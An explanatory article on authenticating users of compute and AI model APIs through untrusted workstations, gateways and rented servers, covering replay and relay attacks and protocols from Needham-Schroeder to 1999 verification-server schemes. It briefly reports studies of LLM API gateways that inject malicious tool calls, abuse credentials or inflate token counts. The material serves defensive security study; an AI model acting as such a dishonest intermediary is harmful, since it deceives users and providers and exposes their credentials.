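# Verifying who is using compute or a model API when the machine in between is not trusted

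## The user, the untrusted host and the validation party

Remote authentication means proving to a distant service that a particular person or organisation is making a request. The proof always passes through the computer the person types on, often through a server that forwards the traffic, and sometimes through a rented server that does the work itself. Ordinary login systems rely on these machines to relay messages faithfully. A smaller body of research, going back more than forty years, covers what a service can still check when the machines might not do so.

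Clarke, Gassend and colleagues (2002) use public terminals to describe the problem in *The untrusted computer problem and camera-based authentication*. A user trusts the terminal to carry out her orders correctly, but most people would not be satisfied with blind trust for something like banking. The researchers wanted to give her authenticated communication with a remote computer she trusts, through the untrusted terminal.

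Companies that sell access to AI models now face the same problem when they give certain customers capabilities that they refuse to everyone else, because they need to know who the customer is. In OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, for example, vetted security researchers meet fewer refusals when they look for software flaws or analyse malware. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that access to the more permissive models may come with limitations, particularly for customers who use third-party platforms, where the company may see less of the user, the environment or the purpose of a request.

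So take a security researcher. A model provider has checked her passport and approved her for a restricted model. Her employer buys model access through a reseller, and her requests go to the reseller's server first. (The case is an illustration. A help page, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, forbids resale, proxying and downstream access under that programme.)

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a server handles a request. It checks the key that the reseller issued to the customer, picks one of the reseller's own accounts with the provider and forwards the request with that account's key. The researcher's encrypted connection ends at the reseller, which opens a second one to the provider. The provider sees a valid key belonging to the reseller, whether the request came from the approved researcher, a colleague of hers, an employee of the reseller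 or a stranger who paid.

### The four parties

The researcher is the *user*, the person or organisation whose identity or entitlement somebody wants to check. She holds a *credential*, here a small security key containing a secret that never leaves it. She knows what she wants to ask but cannot see what happens to her request after it leaves her laptop.

The *host* is the reseller's server and whoever operates it. It carries her messages and may be dishonest. It has access to whatever passes through it in readable form, but not to the secret inside her security key, and most of the defences depend on the host never getting that secret.

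The provider is the *relying party*, the service that decides whether to grant access. It has its own rules and a list of approved people, but it receives all its information about each request through the host.

The *validation party* is separate from the host. It issues one-time values (numbers or codes it accepts only once), checks the answers and vouches for the result to the relying party. In the running case, this could be the company that checked the researcher's passport. It has to keep a record of the values it has issued and how to recognise her credential, but it does not need to read her prompts. A provider can also do this job itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the party that checks a credential the "verifier", and NIST's *Glossary* defines a relying party as one that relies on that verifier's assertion.

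The validation party must be separate from the host so that the host can't pick the one-time values. A host that picked them could reuse an answer it had already recorded.

The arrangement fails if two of the parties secretly cooperate, and the damage depends on which two. A validation party that colludes with the host can confirm that a researcher is present when she isn't, and the provider cannot detect this. If the researcher colludes with the host, for example by lending out her security key for a fee, every check passes but someone else gets access to the model. If the validation party and the provider pool their records, they can link the researcher's passport to every prompt she sends, although this doesn't give anyone false access.

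### Where the host sits

How much a dishonest host can do depends on its position.

| Host | Can read | Can alter | Can delay or withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation the user types into | Keystrokes, passwords, PINs, everything on the screen | What the user sees and what leaves the machine, each separately | Any message in either direction |
| Gateway that forwards requests | Prompts, answers, any keys or passwords in the traffic | Requests, answers, the choice of model, the usage figures | Requests, answers and its own records |
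| Rented server whose owner can open the case | Work in memory and on disk, unless the processor shields it, and sometimes even then | Software, firmware and stored data, including a return to an older version | The whole machine, by stopping or disconnecting it |

A borrowed workstation is the worst of these for the user, because she can see what is going on only through it. If the screen shows a login request, she has no independent way to check that the request is real.

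A user who goes through a gateway at least has her own laptop. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, assume that a gateway's operator may delay, drop, replay, reorder or substitute messages and suppress the record of what happened. This is a worst case to design against, and measurements suggest that most gateways do nothing so crude. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues examined 428 gateways and found that nine (about 2%) inserted malicious tool calls, which are commands that the user's own software then carries out, and 18 (about 4%) abused credentials in transit. Two used adaptive evasion, which makes the true figures hard to know, because a gateway that misbehaves only on a chosen trigger will look fine to a tester who never hits it.

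Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 gateways with harmless coding and setup requests and confirmed no cases of injected content in the 3,332 responses they screened. For identical requests, five of the gateways reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) than the official service did. Neither result shows whether the gateways copied user data, because a gateway can store every conversation, including any passwords in it, and still return correct answers.

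The owner of a rented server has physical access to it. Processor makers offer a partial defence, the *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of the processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine. This protection is weaker against somebody who can open the case. *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) points out that the version of SGX, Intel's TEE, released for servers in 2021 lacks the integrity and replay protection against hardware attacks that the consumer version had. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on earlier versions of SEV, AMD's TEE, that let a malicious cloud provider with physical access install its own firmware and read the protected system. AMD designed a later version, SEV-SNP,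 to prevent these attacks.

Cryptography cannot solve the problem in the last column of the table. No signature can force a host to deliver a message, and Wang and Tian leave availability out of their security model. But a protocol can ensure that when the host lies, the client sees a failure. Xie and colleagues state roughly this aim for their gateway: the host may make a request fail, but it cannot make the client accept a tampered response as a success.

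### Hashes, authentication codes, signatures and nonces

Almost every defence against such hosts combines the same few tools.

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length string that serves as a fingerprint of a piece of data. A hash function computes it from an input of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 beginning 185f8db3. According to NIST, it should be computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a given output, or two different inputs with the same output. A small device can therefore attest to a long document while handling only its hash. But computing a hash requires no secret, so the host can do it as easily as anyone else.

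A message authentication code (MAC) uses a secret key K that the sender and receiver share. The sender computes a tag t = MAC(K, m) and sends it with the message m. The receiver computes the tag again and compares the two. If the host has changed even one character of m, the tags differ, and the host cannot compute a matching tag without K. However, a tag cannot prove to an outsider that the sender wrote the message, because the receiver also has K and could have created both the message and the tag.

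A *digital signature* avoids this problem by using two related keys. The user keeps a private key, sk, and gives out a public key, pk. Producing the signature s = Sign(sk, m) requires the private key, but anyone with the public key can run Verify(pk, m, s) to check whether it is valid. The validation party can therefore check the researcher's signature without holding anything that would let it, or an attacker who broke into its systems, sign as her. A signature does not keep the message secret, and, as NIST notes, it does not protect against replay, because a signed message is still valid when someone delivers it a second time.

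A *nonce*, a value that never repeats with the same key, fills that gap. NIST adds that a nonce need not be unpredictable, but a dishonest host can exploit a predictable one. Suppose the validation party counts upward and has reached 41. The host can ask the researcher's security key to sign 42 and 43 while she is at her desk, then use the signature on 43 after she has gone home. A long random number prevents this, so "nonce" from here on means a random one.

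### Replay and relay

*Replay* means presenting an old, recorded proof as if it were new. Against a password it takes three messages:

1. The researcher sends her password to the gateway, meant for the provider.
2. The gateway forwards it and keeps a copy. The provider accepts.
3. A week later the gateway sends the copy along with a request of its own. The provider accepts again.

The third message works because a password is the same every time, which is why NIST does not count passwords as replay-resistant. Encrypting the connections would not help, because the encryption ends at the gateway.

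Now let the researcher's security key sign a nonce instead:

1. The validation party sends a fresh nonce n, by way of the gateway.
2. The security key returns s = Sign(sk, n). The validation party checks it with pk, strikes n off its list and tells the provider that the researcher has answered.
3. A week later the gateway sends s again. The validation party has meanwhile issued a new nonce n′, and Verify(pk, n′, s) comes out as no.

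The gateway has a complete recording but cannot use it. The provider has to trust that the validation party invalidates used values and is separate from the gateway.

*Relay* is harder to stop. The host passes a fresh challenge to the real holder of the key and returns her answer as its own. For example, the gateway opens a session in the researcher's name and receives a nonce. It forwards the nonce to her with a message that her session has expired and she should log in again. She touches her security key, and the gateway submits her signature. Every check passes because the nonce is new and the signature is genuine and has not been used before. The gateway can do this without learning her private key, as long as she is available to respond.

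One-time codes that a person types by hand have the same flaw. NIST does not classify them as phishing-resistant because typing a code does not tie it to a particular session, so an impostor can pass it along. NIST rates *channel binding* as the strongest remedy. The two ends of an encrypted connection agree on a connection identifier c, and the user's device signs it together with the nonce: s = Sign(sk, (n, c)). If an impostor moves the signature to another connection, c no longer matches and the check fails.

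This check works well against an impostor between two parties who meant to talk directly. In the running case, though, the researcher's connection is supposed to end at the gateway. The provider is on a different connection with a different c, so a strict check would reject an honest gateway as well as a dishonest one. Something else, such as a hash of the request, has to provide the binding across the two connections.

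### Four claims that "verified" can mean

A provider that calls a customer "verified" may mean any of four things, and one can easily be true without the others. The test for every method, from the one-time passwords of the 1980s to the gateway protocols of 2026, is which of the four it establishes, against which host, and who has to be honest for it to work.

The first claim is about *identity*, or who the person is. It rests on identity proofing, the initial check that links a credential to a real person or organisation. Later signatures can't establish this link. If the researcher passed that check with a forged passport, their security key will still produce valid signatures under the false identity.

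*Freshness* is the claim that somebody used the credential just now. A signed nonce establishes this and very little else, because a thief with the security key and its PIN can produce the same signature as the owner. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI's programme has separate controls for identity and freshness. A government ID check connects a person to the account, and a passkey on a physical device then protects each login. OpenAI requires individual members to use such a passkey from September 1, 2026.

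*Intent* is the claim that the person meant to send this request. NIST has a narrower notion, authentication intent, which requires the person to respond explicitly to each login request, for example by pressing a button. This makes it harder for malware to use a security key without its owner's knowledge. But the button press only shows agreement to log in, so the gateway can still attach its own prompt to a valid login. A stronger design signs the request along with the nonce, s = Sign(sk, (n, H(request))), where H is a hash function, so the gateway can't change the request without invalidating the signature. This design still requires the researcher's own computer to be trustworthy. If she uses a borrowed workstation, it can show her one request while sending the security key the hash of another, and she will press the button for the wrong one.

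The remaining claim is about what *software* the machine in the middle is running. The evidence is *remote attestation*, a signed report from hardware on the software a machine has loaded. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, names three roles: an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to deal with the machine. D'Onghia and Lioy (2026), in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*, list the report's contents as measurements (hashes of the software), the verifier's nonce (a one-time value) and a signature over both, so that a machine cannot reuse a report from before somebody tampered with it.

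Relay attacks can defeat checks on machines as well as on people, since a dishonest server could fetch its report from an honest one. Xie and colleagues describe the usual defense, which is to put the key of the current encrypted connection into the signed report with the nonce. Even then, they write, attestation "proves code identity, not benignity". A matching measurement is reassuring only if someone has audited the source code and can rebuild the same program from it. A gateway that passes this test will still forward an impostor's prompt as readily as the researcher's.

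## One-time passwords and smart cards, 1978 to 1993

The first protocols for proving identity across a network were designed for a dishonest machine on the line between two honest computers. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, assume that an intruder can insert a computer into every communication path and use it to copy, alter, replay or invent messages. They also assume that each user has a secure computer to work on. Over the next fifteen years, other researchers dropped the second assumption, moving the user's secret onto a card and eventually treating the workstation as hostile.

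### Needham and Schroeder's authentication server

The protocol depends on a separate *authentication server* (S), an early validation party, which shares a different secret key with each user and service. Suppose the researcher's computer (A) is connecting to the provider (B). S shares the key Ka with A and the key Kb with B. E(K, m) is the message m encrypted with the key K.

1. A → S: A, B, Na. A gives its own name and the provider's, and adds a nonce Na.
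2. S → A: E(Ka, (Na, B, K, E(Kb, (K, A)))). The server makes a new key K for this conversation and sends it to A, together with a sealed packet that only B can open.
3. A → B: E(Kb, (K, A)). A passes the packet on. B opens it and learns K, and that K is for talking to A.
4. B → A: E(K, Nb). B sends a nonce of its own, encrypted with K.
5. A → B: E(K, Nb − 1). A subtracts one and sends the result back, which shows that it knows K.

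Message 2 includes B's name and Na to block two attacks. Without B's name, an intruder could change the name in message 1 to its own, and A would unknowingly set up a conversation with the intruder. Without Na, the intruder could substitute a recorded reply from an earlier session and make A reuse an old key.

B has less protection, because nothing in message 3 shows when the server made the packet. Denning and Sacco's *Timestamps in Key Distribution Protocols* (1981) considers what happens if an old conversation key leaks, and Clark's *Attacking Authentication Protocols* (1996) sets out the attack message by message. The intruder has recorded message 3 from an old session and later obtained the key inside it, K′. It sends the old packet to B again, and B replies with a new nonce encrypted with K′. The intruder decrypts the nonce, subtracts one and returns the answer, so B believes it is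 talking to A. B's nonce is fresh, but anyone with the old key can answer it. *Authentication Revisited* acknowledges the criticism that an enemy could keep impersonating A indefinitely.

Denning and Sacco proposed putting the time in both the server's message and the sealed packet, so that B can reject an old one. Needham and Schroeder had avoided timestamps for live connections because timestamps require a reliable source of time across the whole network, and they later proposed an extra handshake at the start instead. By 1993, most production authentication services, including the widely used login system Kerberos, used timestamps, according to *A Note on the Use of Timestamps as Nonces* (Neuman and Stubblebine, 1993). A smaller weakness remains, described in a protocol catalogue from the French laboratory LSV. An intruder can send the timestamped packet to B a second time, and B will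 take it for another request from A.

Needham and Schroeder had warned that such protocols are "prone to extremely subtle errors", and their own protocols had such errors. The LSV catalogue lists a 1995 relay attack on the public-key version they had also published in 1978. If A opens a session with a dishonest party, that party can pass A's messages to B and pose as A.

Everyone has to trust the authentication server, since it holds all the secret keys and chooses K. If its operator colluded with the machine in between, that machine could read the conversation or pose as either side. The public-key version reduces the risk because its server hands out only public keys. A thief who copies the database gains nothing, but a server that handed out false keys could still let an impostor in.

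### Lamport's chain of passwords

*Password Authentication with Insecure Communication* (Lamport, 1981) describes a way to verify users without keeping a secret on the server. Many systems already stored F(x) instead of the password x, where F is a one-way function, which like a hash function is infeasible to reverse. This protects the password file but does not stop replay, so the user needs a new password for every login. Lamport considered two obvious ways to provide one. The two sides could agree on 1,000 passwords in advance, but both would need a lot of storage. Or the user could send F(x) for the next password during each login, but then one lost or altered message would break the sequence.

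His solution derives all the passwords from one secret. Write Fⁿ(x) for F applied n times to x. The user picks x, computes F¹⁰⁰⁰(x) and gets this value to the server by some method that nobody can tamper with. Lamport suggests copying it down and carrying it to the computer centre. Logins then run down the chain:

| Login | User sends | Server applies F once and expects | Server stores for next time |
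|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F⁹⁹⁹(x) | F¹⁰⁰⁰(x) | F⁹⁹⁹(x) |
| 2 | F⁹⁹⁸(x) | F⁹⁹⁹(x) | F⁹⁹⁸(x) |
| 3 | F⁹⁹⁷(x) | F⁹⁹⁸(x) | F⁹⁹⁷(x) |
| 1,000 | x | F(x) | Nothing: the user starts again with a new secret |

A host that records login 1 learns F⁹⁹⁹(x), but login 2 requires F⁹⁹⁸(x), which the host could get only by running F backwards. The recording is therefore useless for logging in, and so is a stolen copy of the server's file, which contains only a value the user has already used.

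The chain also remains usable after a server crash. Suppose the server restarts from a backup in which it was waiting for password 374, and an intruder has recorded the logins since the backup. If users log in at most once an hour and the crash came less than two hours after the backup, the user can't have gone beyond password 375. The server therefore asks for password 376, applies F to it three times and compares the result with the value in the backup.

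A host gains much more by withholding the code. Suppose the researcher sends F⁹⁹⁹(x) through the gateway. The gateway keeps the code, tells her that the connection failed, and submits the code on its own connection. The provider accepts it because it has not seen it before, and the gateway gets one session in her name. Lamport's claim that "no amount of tampering" with the communication will let an intruder impersonate the user is true of passwords she has not yet sent, but not of the one in transit.

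The gateway can steal more than one session if the user's terminal relies on it for her position in the password sequence. In Lamport's simplest implementation, the server sends a number i and the terminal returns the i-th password. A dishonest gateway could change a request for password 2 into a request for password 900. The terminal would return F¹⁰⁰(x), and the gateway could apply F to it repeatedly to compute every earlier password back to the 2nd. A terminal can prevent this by keeping its own count and refusing large jumps, although it has to allow small ones for crash recovery.

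In a later comment on *Password Authentication with Insecure Communication*, Lamport describes the method as the basis of S/KEY, a login system from the research company Bellcore. The method still requires a computer the user can trust, because she types x into her terminal, which computes the passwords from it. A borrowed workstation would receive x and could compute every password in the chain.

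### Smart cards with and without clocks, keypads and displays

*Authentication and Delegation with Smart-cards* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1990) shows why a user has to trust the computer she wants to use, called the *node*. People can't encrypt in their heads, so she has to give the node the secret itself. If she types a password, the node receives it. A plastic card with a long secret in read-only memory makes guessing harder, but the node reads that secret too. Adding a PIN, as cash machines do, protects her if someone finds the card, but the node then gets both the card's secret and the PIN. In all three cases the node, which might be a public terminal in a hotel, can store what it received and use it later. She also can't give the node only part of her authority or limit that authority to an afternoon.

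Their answer is a card that does the encryption for her. The ideal version has its own keypad, display and clock, holds a private key, and plugs into the workstation. It relies on a *certification authority*, a widely trusted service that signs certificates stating which public key belongs to whom and which machines a user may safely use. A login takes five steps:

1. The user inserts the card. The workstation makes a new pair of keys for the session, the *delegation keys*, and sends the public one to the card with the current time, signed with its own long-term key. It also passes on the certificates that identify it and approve it for this user.
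2. The card checks the signatures and dates, then shows the workstation's name on its display.
3. If the user agrees, she types her PIN on the card's keypad.
4. The card signs a *delegation certificate*. It authorises anyone who can prove knowledge of the private delegation key to act for the user until a stated time.
5. The workstation presents the certificate to another machine, such as a file server, and proves that it has the private delegation key. The file server then lets it act on the user's files.

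The workstation never sees the PIN or the card's private key, so it has nothing to reuse after the certificate expires. Abadi and colleagues give the example of a certificate that lets a workstation handle the user's remote files for the next hour. A thief who copies the certificate but not the private delegation key cannot use it. Today's sender-bound API tokens use the same idea. The workstation can give up its authority early by erasing that key, which protects the user if somebody later breaks into the machine before the certificate expires. The user can also limit the authority she delegates by choosing a role on the card, such as manager or member of a research group.

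But during that hour, a dishonest workstation can do whatever the certificate allows, because the card signs a grant of authority and does not receive the individual requests. The user also depends entirely on the certification authority. If it colluded with a workstation, it could certify a bad machine as safe, or certify a false card key in her name so that someone could impersonate her without her card.

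Nobody sold such a card in 1990. In a later version of the paper, Abadi and colleagues point out that portable computers had the necessary functions and could serve as bulky substitutes. Most of their work concerns cheaper cards that lack one of the parts.

A smart card without a battery can't run a clock, so it can't tell what time it is. A workstation can exploit this in two ways. It can get the card to sign a certificate for a date far in the future, then act for the user when she and her card are absent. It can also get the card to accept the workstation's own approval after that approval has expired. The workstation could supply the time and the user could check it on the display, but the researchers expect that she "will probably not check very carefully". A time service that signs timestamps, and never signs one for a future time, is safer. The card includes the signed timestamp in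 its certificate, and the file server checks the timestamp's age.

**No keypad.** The user has to enter her PIN on the workstation's keyboard. A malicious workstation could record it for somebody who later steals the card, or use it several times while the card is inserted to obtain more roles than she intended. The paper credits Jim Saxe with a way to hide the PIN. The card displays a random number, and the user changes it into her PIN with two commands, "add one" and "next digit". If the card shows 4071 and her PIN is 2963, she adds 8 to the first digit, 9 to the second, 9 to the third and 2 to the fourth, going from 9 back to 0 where necessary. The workstation receives only 8, 9, 9, 2. Next time the card shows a different number, so the same keystrokes would not produce her PIN. The random number acts as a *one-time pad*, a secret used to hide only one message.

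If the card has no display, the user can still enter her PIN on it safely, but the card has no good way to show her which workstation it is connected to. A single light can partly replace the display.

**Signing only.** Another design uses a card with a display but no clock or keypad, which can sign one message and can't check anyone else's signature. The card has to accept whatever name the workstation gives, and the user sees this name without proof that it belongs to the machine in front of her. The file server protects her by checking the workstation's identity before accepting the certificate. A workstation that gives a false name gains little, because the authority goes only to the machine it named. This design also needs a secure connection between the card reader and the workstation.

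The file server can leave that check to a *trusted agent*, a dedicated, physically protected machine that stays online. The card then signs whatever the workstation gives it, but no file server accepts the signature without a matching certificate from the agent. The agent is the closest thing in the paper to a separate validation party. It is a convenient place to keep a blacklist of compromised workstations, but it is also an attractive target. If all the agents are down, nobody can log in.

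The damage a corrupt agent can do depends on the card. If the card makes public-key signatures, the agent cannot impersonate the user, but it could collude with a workstation it should reject and vouch for it. If the card can only run DES, the standard shared-key cipher of the period, the agent obtains the user's private key during login, so an attacker who controls the agent can impersonate everyone who uses it during that time.

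| Card | Whom the user trusts | What a dishonest workstation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory card with PIN | The workstation, completely | Copy the secret and PIN and use them indefinitely |
| Ideal card | Certification authority | Misuse its authority until the certificate expires |
| Ideal card without a clock | Also a time service, or her own reading of the displayed time | With a false time, obtain a future certificate or pass off an expired approval |
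| Ideal card without a keypad | Certification authority, if she hides her PIN with the one-time pad | Record and reuse the PIN if she types it openly |
| Ideal card without a display | Certification authority | Leave her unsure which machine she is approving |
| Signing card, file server checks | Certification authority, time service and file server | Show her a false name, without gaining authority from it |
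| Signing card, agent checks | Certification authority, time service and agent | The same, unless the agent colludes with it |

### The user and the user working through a machine

Unlike the ideal card, the signing card lets the file server identify the workstation it is dealing with, so the server can grant some of that machine's requests and refuse others. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) develop a general theory that covers this case. They separate authentication ("Who said this?") from authorization ("Who is trusted to access this?"). The answer to either question is a *principal*, which can be a person, a machine, a key or a combination of these.

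The theory needs combinations because a server receives every request over some channel, such as a wire from a keyboard or an encrypted connection, and has to work out who made it. If the request has passed through several machines that deserve different amounts of trust, Lampson and colleagues suggest that the server might record its source as "Abadi working through a remote machine" rather than just "Abadi".

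Three relations describe the link between a machine and a person. If A *speaks for* B, the server can treat anything A says as if B had said it. If A *quotes* B, the server has only A's word that B made the statement, and A could be mistaken or lying. If A acts *for* B, A uses authority that B has delegated to it, as Burrows's workstation does in the principal "BurrowsWS for Burrows".

If the researcher lets the gateway's key sign as her, every request the gateway sends counts as hers, including ones she never made. If the provider instead treats the gateway as a separate principal acting for her, it can set a different rule for the gateway's requests. Its access control list, which sets out who may use what, could open the restricted model to requests she signs with her own key and only the ordinary model to "gateway for researcher". The same approved person may be behind both kinds of request,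 but the provider can rely on those from the gateway only as far as it trusts the gateway.

An access rule can also require two principals to agree. Lampson and colleagues use this to revoke credentials when the most secure source of information is hard to reach. That source makes long-lasting statements, and a second source that is easy to reach makes statements that expire quickly. A credential counts only while both sources support it, so an attacker who takes over the second source can delay a revocation but cannot create a credential alone.

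The theory assumes that each machine's hardware and local operating system are trustworthy. An access rule can name a particular workstation, but someone has to decide beforehand how far to trust it.

### Molva and Tsudik's card without an owner

Molva and Tsudik (1993) drop that assumption in *Authentication Method with Impersonal Token Cards*. They have in mind public terminals at conferences and hotels, and treat the workstations, their software and the network as completely untrusted. They also object to the cost of earlier designs, which needed a card reader on every workstation and an office to record which card belonged to whom.

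The card doesn't plug into anything and isn't tied to a particular user. It has a display, a clock, one button and a serial number on the back, and people could buy one in a shop, lend it to a friend or throw it away. It contains a secret key, Kc, which the maker computes by encrypting the serial number with a master key. The authentication server holds that master key and each user's PIN. The server can recompute any card's key from its serial number, so it doesn't need a list of cards.

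1. The user presses the button. The card shows the time T and a long number N = E(Kc, T), which nobody can predict without Kc.
2. She adds her PIN to the first digits of N, one digit at a time and without carrying. In the paper's example N begins 945252 and the PIN is 267190, which gives 102342. (The paper's own figure subtracts instead.) She types her name, the serial number, the time and the combined number Ku, which is this result followed by the rest of N.
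3. The workstation sends the server her name, the serial number, T and E(Ku, T). It does not send Ku itself.
4. The server recomputes Kc, N and Ku and checks that E(Ku, T) matches. It replies with two values, E(Ku, f(T)) for the workstation and E(Kc, f(T)) for the user. Here f is a simple change to the time whose result can never be a valid time, so an old N can't pass for the server's answer.
5. The workstation shows the second value on its screen. She presses the button again and compares it with the value on her card. If they match, she has reached the real server, since only the server and the card can compute it.

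The user doesn't have to trust the workstation for the last check. Much as in Saxe's method, a different secret number hides her PIN each time, so a workstation that collects hundreds of her codes still cannot work out the PIN. For users who dislike arithmetic, Molva and Tsudik suggest labelling the first ten digits of N from 0 to 9, so that each digit of the PIN shows which digit to type.

Because the card has no owner, an attacker who learns a user's PIN can log in as her with any card from the shop until she changes the PIN. With a personal card, the attacker would also have to steal the card. Anyone who controls the workstation and reads the card's display over her shoulder can work out the PIN by subtraction, using the displayed number and the number she types. Anyone with a card can also try out PINs at the server, so the server needs to limit failed attempts.

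Molva and Tsudik assume that the card displays correct values and that it is hard to extract its key or set back its clock. If someone who lends out a card extracted its key and colluded with the owner of a workstation, they could recover the PIN of everyone who borrowed that card and used it there. The server is a bigger risk because it stores the PINs and the master key, and anyone who stole both could log in as any user.

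The workstation gets Ku even if the card and the server are honest. Molva and Tsudik intend this, since one goal of the protocol is to delegate the user's identity to the workstation for a limited time. But until Ku expires, the workstation can send any request in the user's name. Researchers worked on this problem in 1999, using a separate verification server.

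## Confirming what the host sends: verification servers and security keys, 1999 to 2026

A smart card without a display signs whatever the host gives it, so a user who types her text and gets back a valid signature can't tell which text the card received. Delegating authority for an hour at a time, as the smart cards of 1990 did, only limits how long she is exposed. Stabell-Kulø, Arild and Myrvang (1999), in *Providing Authentication to Messages Signed with a Smart Card in Hostile Environments*, looked for a way to use such a card on a machine she doesn't trust, such as one in an internet café. They point out that if she has to trust the machine to pass on her text, she could just as well let the machine sign it.

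Only the user knows what she meant to sign, so she has to take part in the check after the card has signed. But she can't verify a digital signature in her head. Stabell-Kulø and colleagues give that job to an online *verification server*, separate from the host. The server's answer returns through the untrusted machine, so she and the server protect it with a secret they share in advance.

### The 1999 protocol

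Suppose the researcher is at a conference and wants to order 8 processors from a cloud provider, using a borrowed workstation with a card reader. For each order she has a sheet with three secrets on it. The first is a *substitution table*, which gives each of 40 characters (the digits, the capital letters, space, full stop, $ and @) a different number from 0 to 39, in random order. The second is a one-time pad, a row of random numbers. The third is a long random number Y. The server has copies of the table and the pad, but only the hash of Y, H(Y).

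The protocol has eight messages, where X is the text of her order:

1. User → workstation: X.
2. Workstation → card: X. The card has no way to check that the text is hers.
3. Card → workstation: the text, signed with the card's private key.
4. Workstation → verification server: the same signed text.
5. Verification server → public server: a signed certificate containing the card's name, X and H(X, H(Y)). The verification server issues it only if the card's signature is valid. The certificate links the order to Y without revealing Y.
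6. Verification server → workstation: Z, which is the text converted into numbers with the substitution table and the pad.
7. Workstation → user: Z. She converts the text she meant to sign in the same way and compares the results.
8. User → public server: Y, if the numbers match.

The public server only stores certificates, and the verification server could store them itself. The cloud provider collects the order, the card's signature, the certificate and Y. It hashes Y to check that it matches the certificate. Because nobody else knew Y, its release is evidence that the researcher checked and accepted the order.

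She also signs a general statement in advance, using the theory of Lampson and colleagues. The statement makes her responsible for a text only if the card signed it, the verification server confirmed the signature and linked the text to Y, and Y is available.

### An order for 8 processors

To work out Z, the researcher first writes the number of characters in front of the text, so "8" becomes "18". She looks up each character in the substitution table, adds the pad entry for that position, and subtracts 40 if the sum is 40 or more. In the example below, which uses the numbers on the paper's sample sheet, the workstation has changed her order to 80 before passing it to the card.

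| | Length | First character | Second character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad entry | 31 | 25 | 08 |
| Her order, with numbers from the substitution table | 1 → 27 | 8 → 00 | |
| Z that she expects | 18 | 25 | |
| Order the card signed, with numbers from the same table | 2 → 13 | 8 → 00 | 0 → 05 |
| Z that the server returns | 04 | 25 | 13 |

She expects 18 25 and sees 04 25 13, so she does not release Y. The workstation now has a valid card signature on an order for 80 processors, but it can't complete the order.

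The workstation could try to hide the change by deleting the 13 at the end, which is easy. Without the length in front, her "8" would become 31 and the server would return 31 30 for "80", so the workstation could hide the change just by deleting the 30. Because the length is included, the workstation must also change the 04 to 18.

The substitution table makes this difficult. If the characters were numbered in the usual order, 2 and 1 would differ by one, and the workstation could correct the answer by subtracting 1. With a secret order, the difference could be any of 39 values, so a guess has a 1 in 39 chance, or about 2.6%. Changing 8 to 64 would require two different corrections, with combined odds of about 1 in 1,500.

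The workstation could also try to guess Y and confirm the order itself. A random six-digit Y would be too short because the certificate is public, so the workstation could hash all million codes and see which one fits. A server that allowed only three tries would limit the chance of guessing Y through the server to 3 in 1,000,000, but the workstation could test the hashes without contacting it. The sample sheet therefore has a Y of 16 hexadecimal digits, which allows about 18 billion billion values.

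The order for "8" uses two pad entries, and the paper's sample message of 23 characters uses 25. The user then has to discard the whole sheet, because if she reused it, the workstation could compare two answers for the same position and calculate the difference between two characters. It needs that difference to hide a change.

The arithmetic is slow. In preliminary tests, people took 7 to 8 seconds per character at first and 3 to 4 with experience, so the sample message would take a beginner about three minutes to check and an experienced user about a minute and a half. Stabell-Kulø and colleagues call their method usable in practice "but slightly awkward", and recommend it for short messages.

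### Collusion between the server and the host

They claim that a false signature requires collusion between the verification server and the host, and that the host can otherwise only deny service.

Collusion between the workstation and the server defeats the protocol. The workstation gives the card an order for 80 processors, and the server issues a certificate for 80 but sends back the numbers 18 25. The researcher sees the numbers she expects and releases Y. The provider receives a complete set of valid evidence for an order the researcher never made. This would be harder for either machine alone, because the workstation doesn't have the numbers she expects and the server can't make the card sign a false order.

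However, the claim holds only if the provider knows the protocol's rules and follows them. The card signs the order for 80 processors in message 3 whether or not anyone colludes, so a provider that accepts an ordinary card signature, without asking for the certificate and Y, will start all 80.

Even with such a provider, the claim isn't strictly true, because the workstation has that 1 in 39 chance of hiding a one-character correction. If the researcher assumes that a mismatch is her own arithmetic mistake and tries again with new sheets, three attempts give the workstation a total chance of about 7.5%, much worse than the six-digit code's 3 in 1,000,000. A larger character set would lower the workstation's chances, but she would need a longer table.

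The sheet also has to stay secret. If she does the sums on the workstation's calculator, or leaves the sheet in view of its camera, the workstation can compute the expected numbers without the server. She also has to do the check every time, because if she releases Y without comparing the numbers, she has approved whatever the card signed.

The denial of service mentioned in the second half of the claim is a real limitation. The workstation can block the order, withhold the server's answer or delete Y on its way to the public server. It can also waste her sheets by having the card sign junk. The protocol doesn't keep her text confidential either, because the workstation receives it as she types.

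### Whether the design is minimal

Stabell-Kulø and colleagues also argue that their design is minimal if the card has no trusted channel to the user. Protecting data against changes requires either a tamper-proof channel or a shared secret. A card without a display has no such channel, so the design needs a shared secret. It also needs another party to verify the signature, because the user can't do it herself.

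This argument is informal, and their own plans for future work weaken it. They wanted to remove the verification server by storing the pads and substitution tables on the card, at 100 to 150 bytes per set. The card could then convert the text it received into numbers, and the workstation would only display them. The user already trusts the card with her private key, so she wouldn't have to trust anyone new. The shared secret and the user's own check seem necessary, but the separate server does not.

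They also considered using a mobile phone. The server would send her the text and Y over the phone network, and she would compare the text on the phone's screen with her order. This would remove the arithmetic, but the server would have to know Y, and she would have to trust it not to release Y before she did.

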